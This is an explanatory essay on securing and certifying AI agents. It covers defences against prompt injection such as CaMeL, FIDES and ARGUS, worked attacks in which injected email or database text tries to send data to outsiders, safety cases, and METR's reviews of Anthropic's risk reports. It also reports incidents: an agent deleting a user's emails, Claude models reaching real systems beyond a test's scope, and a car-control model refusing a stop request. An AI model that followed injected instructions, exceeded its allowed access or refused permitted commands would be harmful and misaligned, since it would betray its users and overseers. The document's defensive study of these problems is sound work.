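Salako and Muhammad describe how this works in an automated car, using what engineers call a doer/checker design. Learned software predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate checker examines each proposal. Approved paths go to the steering and brakes. If the checker rejects a path, the car can switch to a fallback, such as a controlled stop.

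The assessor now needs to believe only three claims: no proposal reaches the brakes without passing the checker, the checker rejects dangerous proposals, and the fallback is safe. The planner doesn't always have to be right. Engineers can verify the first claim by established methods because it concerns wiring and ordinary code. For the second, the checker could use the SPIDER robot's formula, which gives about 40 metres at 50 km/h, and reject any plan that doesn't start braking by that distance. Engineers can check that arithmetic for every speed without understanding the neural network that made the plan.

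The design has two weak points. A checker that relies on the planner's detector will approve a path through a pedestrian the detector missed. The fallback can also be unsafe, as it was when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

An agent acts through tool calls, so the natural place for a checker is between the model's request for a call and the software that carries it out. What the checker should check is less obvious, because there is no formula for whether an agent should send an email as there is for stopping distances. The main designs for agents therefore check whose text led to the action.

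### One request, six designs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they propose six designs that limit what an agent can do.

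An example from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, shows the differences. A user asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the emails and then decides what to do next, so the instruction can influence that decision. The six designs would handle the request roughly like this:

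| Design | What happens | What the attacker's email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "forward this week's Project X emails to my manager", and never sees the result | Get itself forwarded |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of steps before it reads any email | Change the summary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only yes or no to "is this about Project X?" | Get itself included |
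| Dual LLM | A planner with tools never reads the emails, and a reader without tools writes the summary | Change the summary |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes the steps as a program, which ordinary software runs | Change the summary |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Anything it could do before, because this design guards against malicious text in the request itself |

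The first design is the safest, but it doesn't let the model write a summary. The others give the model more freedom, and the attacker gains some influence over what the model writes.

### The request as a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working version of the fifth design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its parts. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. For this request, it might be:

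```
emails = search_email("Project X", days=7)
summary = reader("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them where the planner can't see them. The reader, a language model without tools, summarizes them. The attacker's instruction may fool the reader, but the reader can only return text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can change only the value of a variable. No line of the program sends a second email, so the theft fails however persuasive the instruction is.

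Control-flow integrity means that the agent can make only those tool calls that appear in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. It doesn't protect the contents of the calls. If the plan involves looking up the manager's address in emails, an attacker could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from, and developers can write policies that block a call if, for example, the recipient isn't allowed to see the data.

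Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a related system called FIDES around such records, a technique known as information-flow control. Every piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces takes the strictest labels among them. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one email, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cat. Before each call, ordinary software applies two rules:

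- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner decides each step as it goes and can open an email. If it does, its context counts as untrusted, and the first rule stops it from sending anything. To complete the request, it has to leave the emails unopened, have the reader summarise them, and pass on the summary without reading it.

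FIDES can also restrict the reader to a yes-or-no answer. Developers may decide to let such an answer influence an action, since the attacker then controls only a single bit. This is reassuring if the question is whether an email mentions Project X, but not if it is whether the department head has approved a refund, because a false yes is enough to get the refund paid.

### What the guarantee leaves out

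The attacker can still make the summary false. The manager might read that Project X is on schedule when it is three weeks late, or see a planted request to approve a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a subtler attack, in which the reader uses invisible characters to hide confidential details in replies to outsiders.

The attacker can also choose between actions that the program already contains. If the program includes the rule "if the project is late, email the client", a false email can trigger that message. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the planner wrote both branches.

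The guarantee for secrets is limited too. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent secret data from flowing directly into a public action, but an observer may still learn something secret from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent emails a lawyer only when a contract has expired, anyone who sees the email learns that the contract has expired. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something secret.

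The guarantee assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are right. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in a tool's description or in text that the user pastes into her request. It also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails without any attacker, and a planner that misunderstood a trusted request could do the same.

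### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't hold in this setup. They applied CaMeL separately to each of three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

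The first two agents behaved correctly. The coordinator then put the summary into its instructions for the third agent, which trusts everything from the coordinator. The third agent's planner treated the hidden instruction as part of its orders and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the outsider. Each agent had followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, so a safety case with a separate sound argument for each agent would have missed the problem.

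The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data, which the receiving planner can't read. They tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none once the extra channel was added. The zero is weak evidence because no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence. The stronger evidence is the explanation of why the attack can't work, and the finding that all the attacks that got past the individual agents had used the route the new channel closes.

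### The cost in finished tasks

In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, on multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extra channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write its program before it sees any data, so developers have to tell it exactly what form each tool's results will take. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters.

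How much usefulness an agent loses through isolation depends mainly on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains, as with summarising emails for a manager. On such tasks, an isolated agent can be almost as useful as an unrestricted one. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simple split between planner and reader on web pages. None of 210 attacks succeeded, and the agent still summarised nine of ten clean pages adequately, though the paper calls this a friendly case. "Do what Alice asked in her email" is data-dependent, so a planner that can't read the email can't work out which tool calls to make.

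Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that most comparisons exaggerate the cost. Researchers usually compare a restricted agent working alone with an unrestricted one that never has to ask permission. In practice, companies often make unrestricted agents ask a person before any consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that knows the rules and plans around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

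| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Uses labels and asks only when a rule would block it | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, restrictions made the agent more independent because it no longer had to ask about actions that were already known to be safe under the rules. The comparison assumes that people reject every malicious request, which favours the agent that asks most often. Prudentia still failed or needed help on about four tasks in ten.

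### Letting the email decide, with an auditor

*ARGUS* proposes a defence for data-dependent tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill requesting a "service charge" to another account. A rule that allows only the payment tool would let both payments through. ARGUS records which passages influenced each decision and marks those without trustworthy support. Before a payment, it checks that the unmarked passages alone justify the amount and the recipient, and that the payment is within the user's request.

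The researchers compared it with eight other defences on 320 attacks. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| ToolFilter (allows only the tools the request implies) | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| DRIFT (compares actions with an earlier plan) | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the request) | 1.6% | 65.0% |
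| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |

ARGUS has the best balance in this table, but the benchmark contains only 40 distinct tasks, so the loss of usefulness amounts to two tasks. Under attack, the agent completed the user's real task only 34% of the time, slightly less often than with no defence.

But ARGUS offers no guarantee, because a language model marks the passages and makes the checks, and a clever text might fool it too. When people who knew every detail of the defence rewrote the attacks, the success rate rose only to 5.9%, though it rose from 2.5% to 15% for attacks hidden in messages between agents. However, these people submitted one final version of each attack. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers who could keep revising beat MELON at least 76% of the time.

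In one of the failures, ARGUS approved payment of a forged invoice because the invoice was the only evidence of where to send the money and its contents were consistent. The researchers conclude that such cases need signed records and checks on who issued them.

### An operational design domain for an agent

Carmakers reduce the number of situations they must prove safe by restricting where a car may drive itself, and several researchers have proposed similar restrictions for agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an agent's operational design domain (ODD) by its use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and severity of failure, and lists 52 candidate uses in finance. An agent outside its domain should stop, refuse or call for help.

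Restricting an agent to an operational design domain (ODD) requires a way to detect inputs that fall outside it. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which concerns automatic checking of AI reasoning, argues that an ODD must be a condition that developers declare in advance and that software can check from the form of the input. "Messages from addresses in the company directory, without attachments" would qualify. "Routine correspondence" would not, because a model would have to judge what is routine, and an attacker can write an email that looks routine. The paper acknowledges that domains meeting this standard are narrow.

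*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent at three points. The first layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules. The second checks whether the current situation is inside the operational design domain (ODD), which covers physical surroundings, sensors, context, authority and social norms. The third controls the action as it happens. Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, and the second layer cancels one visit because a clinical procedure has closed the room.

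If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works with a probability of 99%, all three work with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related. The 99% is difficult to establish. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps depend on one another, that one model may serve several layers, and that a new model requires new estimates. Security is not their main subject, and such probabilities mean little against an attacker who looks for cases where a layer fails.

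The second layer also limits which tools the agent may use and how long it may work before checking in. These limits are simpler and need no probabilities. If software outside the model had made OpenClaw stop after every ten deletions, Yue would have lost ten emails instead of more than 200, even though the model no longer had her instruction.

### Limits that software can enforce

Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, draws a similar lesson from a year of running a commercial agent, and recommends specialised tools whose limits are in code and not in the model's judgement. Here is how some limits might work for an email agent, with invented amounts:

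| Limit | Can ordinary software enforce it? | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may draft emails but not send them | Yes | Get a misleading draft past the user |
| It may write only to people in the company directory | Yes | Mislead a colleague |
| It may visit only listed websites | Yes | Leak data through a listed site |
| It may spend at most £300 a day | Yes | Steal £300 a day |
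| It may act only on honest requests | No | Lie |

If the company reviews payments every week, the spending limit means that an attacker can steal at most £2,100 before someone has a chance to notice. No amount of attack testing could support this claim, which holds even for attacks that nobody has imagined, provided that the attacker can't change the limit or avoid it by using a second agent.

Other limits have more gaps than they seem. Lists of permitted websites block traffic to an attacker's own site, but *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an attacker can route data through a permitted site that redirects visitors elsewhere. Rules may also depend on how information is labeled. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) turns a vague privacy goal into a rule that no email may contain event details private to people other than its recipient. Software can enforce this rule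 exactly, but only after a person or model has decided which details are private.

### The honest email that gets blocked

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent makes it ignore true claims along with false ones. In their refund example, an agent that is not allowed to act on the email stops the forger but also leaves the honest employee unpaid. Their proof describes this trade-off.

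One reply is to give agents narrower tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think isolation would rarely make an email assistant less useful, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on what strangers write. That is plausible for their examples, such as "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", but not for "handle my email", where the emails determine nearly everything the assistant has to do.

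A developer could still turn that request into a fixed menu. The reader would sort each email into one of a few categories, and ordinary software would take the action for that category. An attacker can choose the category, so the developer should ask what would happen if the attacker always chose the worst one:

| Category | Action | If an attacker chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Move it to a folder for 30 days | The user may miss something important but can recover it |
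| Meeting request | Offer a free slot | Strangers fill her calendar |
| Question | Draft a reply for her to send | She may send a bad draft |
| Invoice | Hold it until she approves | Nothing, if she checks it properly |

Restricting an agent makes its safety checkable mainly by reducing the number of actions to examine. An agent that handles email could receive an unlimited number of different messages, but if it can take only four actions, only those four need to be examined. The restriction also makes the agent less helpful, since it can't do anything else.

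Verifying senders solves a different part of the problem. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) notes that the text of a command can't establish who sent it. A signed record from the expenses system does identify its sender, so even an isolated agent could trust the record and pay the refund. This works well inside an organisation but helps much less with new customers, because no such records exist for them.

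A person decides the remaining cases. To limit the number of questions, Kolluri and colleagues let the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, she reads and approves it once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. But her approval also covers any instructions she can't see, such as white text on a white background. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that this kind of approval depends on the review screen showing what the agent received. The screen should therefore display the exact text sent to the model, including anything the email's formatting would hide.

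## What could a certificate for an AI agent credibly say?

A company that has restricted its email agent may want a certificate to show to customers or an insurer. The signer must commit to specific claims about the agent and to a date or event after which those claims lapse. AI developers have been writing similar claims about whole models for about two years, and safety engineers have found many problems with them.

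### Safety cases for whole models

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers of the most capable models should write safety cases. They sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or, for very advanced systems, that a trustworthy AI adviser considers it safe. Later that year, Marie Buhl and colleagues described what a safety case should contain and how companies and governments could use it. The UK AI Security Institute also began working on safety cases in 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, its researchers then built on Clymer's work in several outline cases, including one for the claim that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

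Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, where GSN originated, and they think these cases share little with the practice beyond its name. Their main complaint is that most of the AI cases start too late, at the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and checking that it survives a bird strike is only one step among many. For a language model, the equivalent decisions might include what to leave out of the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

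They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The template leaves out the difficult step, which is explaining why a model that failed a set of hacking tests would also fail with better tools or with a user more patient than the testers.

AI researchers have a reasonable reply to the complaint about timing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engine's designers choose its properties, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests than one in aviation does, but it can still justify the choices that developers make.

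The two groups also disagree about how much a company's culture matters. Hilton and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, imply that arguments about culture are relevant only to less capable systems. The York group suggests that culture matters more for capable systems, because an organisation needs to be more careful with a powerful system it doesn't understand. The Nimrod inquiry gives some support to the York view, since the people who wrote that safety case had the information they needed and didn't use it.

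Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the whole approach. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which engineers gather throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but Greenblatt is presumably worried about the ones companies will actually write.

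### A car that refused to stop

The company that sells an agent often didn't train the model inside it. It can't inspect the training data or change how the model learned, so it can't make the through-life argument that the York group wants. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in cars. It tests Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken request into a command. One program transcribes the speech, a language model chooses a command, and a script carries it out. The researchers spoke the same 30 requests to the system with each of four language models, on a laptop rather than in a moving car.

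Three of the models took up to about five seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres. The slowest response from the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds, during which the car would cover nearly 1.5 km. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and an unnecessary refusal in a chat window is only annoying. In another run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was blank, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change to the left lane.

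The study is small and newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. Its accuracy scores are even less informative. They measure how often the models agreed with a set of simple keyword rules, which was between 57% and 70% of the time, but those rules respond to "Please speed up" with a lane change, so disagreeing with them was sometimes sensible. The study's safety argument, drawn in GSN, is also incomplete in places, including the branch for a monitor that would catch bad commands, because nobody has established how such a monitor would work.

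The refusal shows why a certificate has to cover the assembled agent, including its instructions, tools and permissions. A model's good record in chat would have been no evidence that it would stop a car.

### An assessor who accepted the conclusion but not the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), described the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report.

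Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much longer. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers do not want, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, meaning that no serious hazard is missing from the list. The factory press example left this assumption unstated. The report states it, but defends it in about two of its 186 pages.

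METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

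In Clymer's terms, the reviewers relied mainly on an inability argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable, so their verdict may not last long. In March, METR (2026) had relied on another kind of evidence that may not last. It accepted that the risk from an earlier model was very low, partly because people had been using it for weeks without a disaster. A few weeks of ordinary use can reveal common problems but not rare ones.

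The terms of a review also affect what outsiders can learn from it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither. In November, METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers were less able to check METR's better-informed conclusions. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

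Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The concern about closeness is serious, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But METR does disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because a critical review doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

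### What existing certificates attest

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. The certificate attests that the organisation's management system meets the standard. It does not attest that any particular agent is safe, so a certified company's agent could still forward invoices to strangers.

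In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents. It combines an audit of a company's safeguards with regular adversarial tests of the agent. A certificate attests that the safeguards met the standard and that the tests took place. To judge how well the agent resists attack, a customer would still need to know who the testers were and how hard they tried.

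Common Criteria, a much older scheme for products such as smart cards, comes closest to answering that question. Its evaluators rate attacks by the effort they require, and EVITA's points for cars are based on the same method. At the higher levels, the evaluators try to break the product themselves. The certificate then attests that they found no weakness an attacker of a stated strength could exploit. It covers one version of the product in one configuration.

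That last condition is easy to meet for a smart card but difficult for an agent. Lee and colleagues observe that another company often maintains the model and may update it without notice, so the agent's owner can't freeze the configuration the assessor examined. They propose software that updates the safety case after each round of testing, an independent body that checks it, and a public-sector registry that keeps every approved version. This would at least make changes easier to trace.

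### A short case for a narrow agent

Suppose a firm of 50 people wants a certificate for an email agent that can read all its owner's mail, reply to known contacts and pay nobody. A known contact is an address on a list that the owner has approved and the agent can't edit. The case might contain these three claims, with invented limits:

| | Permissions | Attack | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
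| Claim | Whatever an email contains, the agent cannot write to an address off the list, delete mail or make a payment | A skilled outsider with 40 hours and only public information has at most a 5% chance of making it reveal confidential mail to a contact | At most one reply in 1,000 is one that its owner would have stopped |
| Evidence | A review of the code that carries out its requests, and failed attempts to take every forbidden action with the agent's own login | 59 such people attack it separately for 40 hours each, and all fail | 10,000 draft replies to real mail, with at most four such errors |
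| Defeater | The live system differs from the one the assessor reviewed | New software lets attackers do 40 hours' work in one | Owners skim the drafts and miss errors |
| Expires | When the tools, login or code change, or after a year | When the model or its instructions change, when someone publishes a new kind of attack, or after 90 days | When the model or the agent's job changes, when monitoring finds too many errors, or after a year |

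The permissions claim is the strongest because ordinary code enforces it, whatever strangers write to the agent. But it covers only what it literally describes. Although the agent can't pay an invoice, an attacker might get it to tell the finance department, a known contact, that its owner has approved one. A known contact's address might also belong to a mailing list with 500 members.

The defeater has a precedent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An argument that the models could do no harm because they were isolated would have been valid but based on a false premise. The firm should therefore have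 software that tries every day to send a forbidden message from the live system and raises an alarm if the message gets through.

### What 3,000 failed attacks establish

For the attack claim, it would be cheaper to count failed emails. If testers send 3,000 independent attacks and none succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, but only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as the ones they sent. If one real attack in ten uses a new trick that works 20% of the time, and the others succeed 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is

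0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

That is about 20 times the bound, and the testers would have had no warning of it from the test. The bound also assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently. If the 3,000 emails were variations on 30 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only 30 observations and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

The draft case therefore counts attackers instead of emails. If each attacker of the stated kind had more than a 5% chance of succeeding in 40 hours, the chance that all 59 would fail would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. At £100 an hour, the test's 2,360 hours would cost £236,000. That is far too much for a firm of 50 people, but a supplier could spread the cost over thousands of customers who use the same agent with the same settings.

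Even this expensive test supports only a modest claim. If each attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 attackers working separately succeeds is 64%. The result also doesn't cover someone who spends 400 hours, or a group that shares what it learns.

The firm could instead make the leak impossible by using software that tracks who may read each piece of information and limits every reply to material the recipient has already seen. Preventing the leak would then become part of the permissions claim, and the attack tests would matter much less. But the agent could no longer use emails the client hasn't seen to answer the client's questions. That restriction might be worthwhile for a solicitor whose contacts include the other side's solicitor.

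### Ten days of drafts

The claim about ordinary errors is easier to test because honest correspondents do not change their emails to defeat the agent. If each of the firm's 50 people gets 20 draft replies a day, they will have 10,000 to check in ten working days. If errors occur independently, finding four serious ones would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.92 per 1,000, just within the claimed limit of one per 1,000. At that limit, the firm could still send an average of one bad reply every working day, so it has to decide in advance whether "bad" means a clumsy sentence or a disclosed salary.

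The trial also has to resemble real use. OpenClaw had behaved well for weeks on Summer Yue's small test inbox before it deleted mail from her large one. So the firm should test its agent on mailboxes as large as the ones it will handle, and at busy times such as the end of the financial year.

Certain events end each of the three claims early, but such an event may go unnoticed, so each claim also has a fixed expiry date. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A certificate that lapsed only when someone discovered a fault would have stayed in force for all eleven months.

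### The same case with the open web

If the firm lets the agent visit any website, run code, write to anyone and use a company credit card, the certificate can say very little about what the agent's permissions prevent. An agent that can open any web page can leak a document by including its text in the address of a page it requests. The assessor could still rely on limits that someone else enforces, such as the bank's limit on the card, but these cover only a few of the possible harms.

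An agent with this much freedom can do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Because this rate comes from a hacking exercise, it doesn't estimate how often an office assistant would misbehave. But it is a strong reason not to assume that an agent with broad access will stay within a task's intended limits.

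The attack claim also fails, because anyone who can publish a web page can now attack the agent and the claim's description of the attacker no longer fits. Suppose the agent reads 200 pages a day on 250 days a year, one page in 100 contains an attack, and each attack has a 0.1% chance of working. The agent meets 500 attacks a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. After a successful attack, the narrow agent might send a contact something confidential, whereas this one might do anything its logins allow. The firm could truthfully report that 59 people had failed to break it, but that test result would not put a bound on the danger.

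The claim about ordinary errors is credible only for specific jobs. The firm could measure how often the agent books the wrong train, but it can't sample "whatever the user asks", because new uses will keep appearing. An average error rate is also less informative when the consequences of errors vary so much. One mistake in 1,000 may be acceptable if the worst mistake is an awkward reply, but not if the agent might wipe a shared drive.

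These errors are also harder to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for incidents like the four unauthorised intrusions, but missed a set of tests that also had internet access and included one of the four. A second search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. An owner who sees only the agent's final answer is unlikely to notice such an error.

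### Who would sign?

Lee and colleagues support a form of conditional approval, in which an accredited body checks a safety case before deployment and again as new test results arrive. Feakins and colleagues also think safety engineering methods can help with AI, provided developers apply them from the start of a project. On either view, an assessor could reasonably sign the narrow agent's case for as long as its conditions hold.

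Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Her concern is about catastrophic risks from whole models, and METR's difficulties with Anthropic's report support it. It applies much less to the claim that an email agent can't write to an address that is not on its list, which an outsider could disprove with a single message.

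Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent cannot carry out every honest request and refuse every forged one when the two look identical, so no assessor should certify that it will. The narrow case instead accepts that some forgeries may succeed and limits what they can achieve.

An assessor also has a practical reason to refuse, because customers may see the word "certified" and assume that the agent is safe in general, even if every claim on the certificate is true. The assessor could reduce this risk by printing the remaining danger as prominently as the claims. For the narrow agent, the warning might read, "An attacker may be able to make this agent send false or confidential information to anyone on its contact list."
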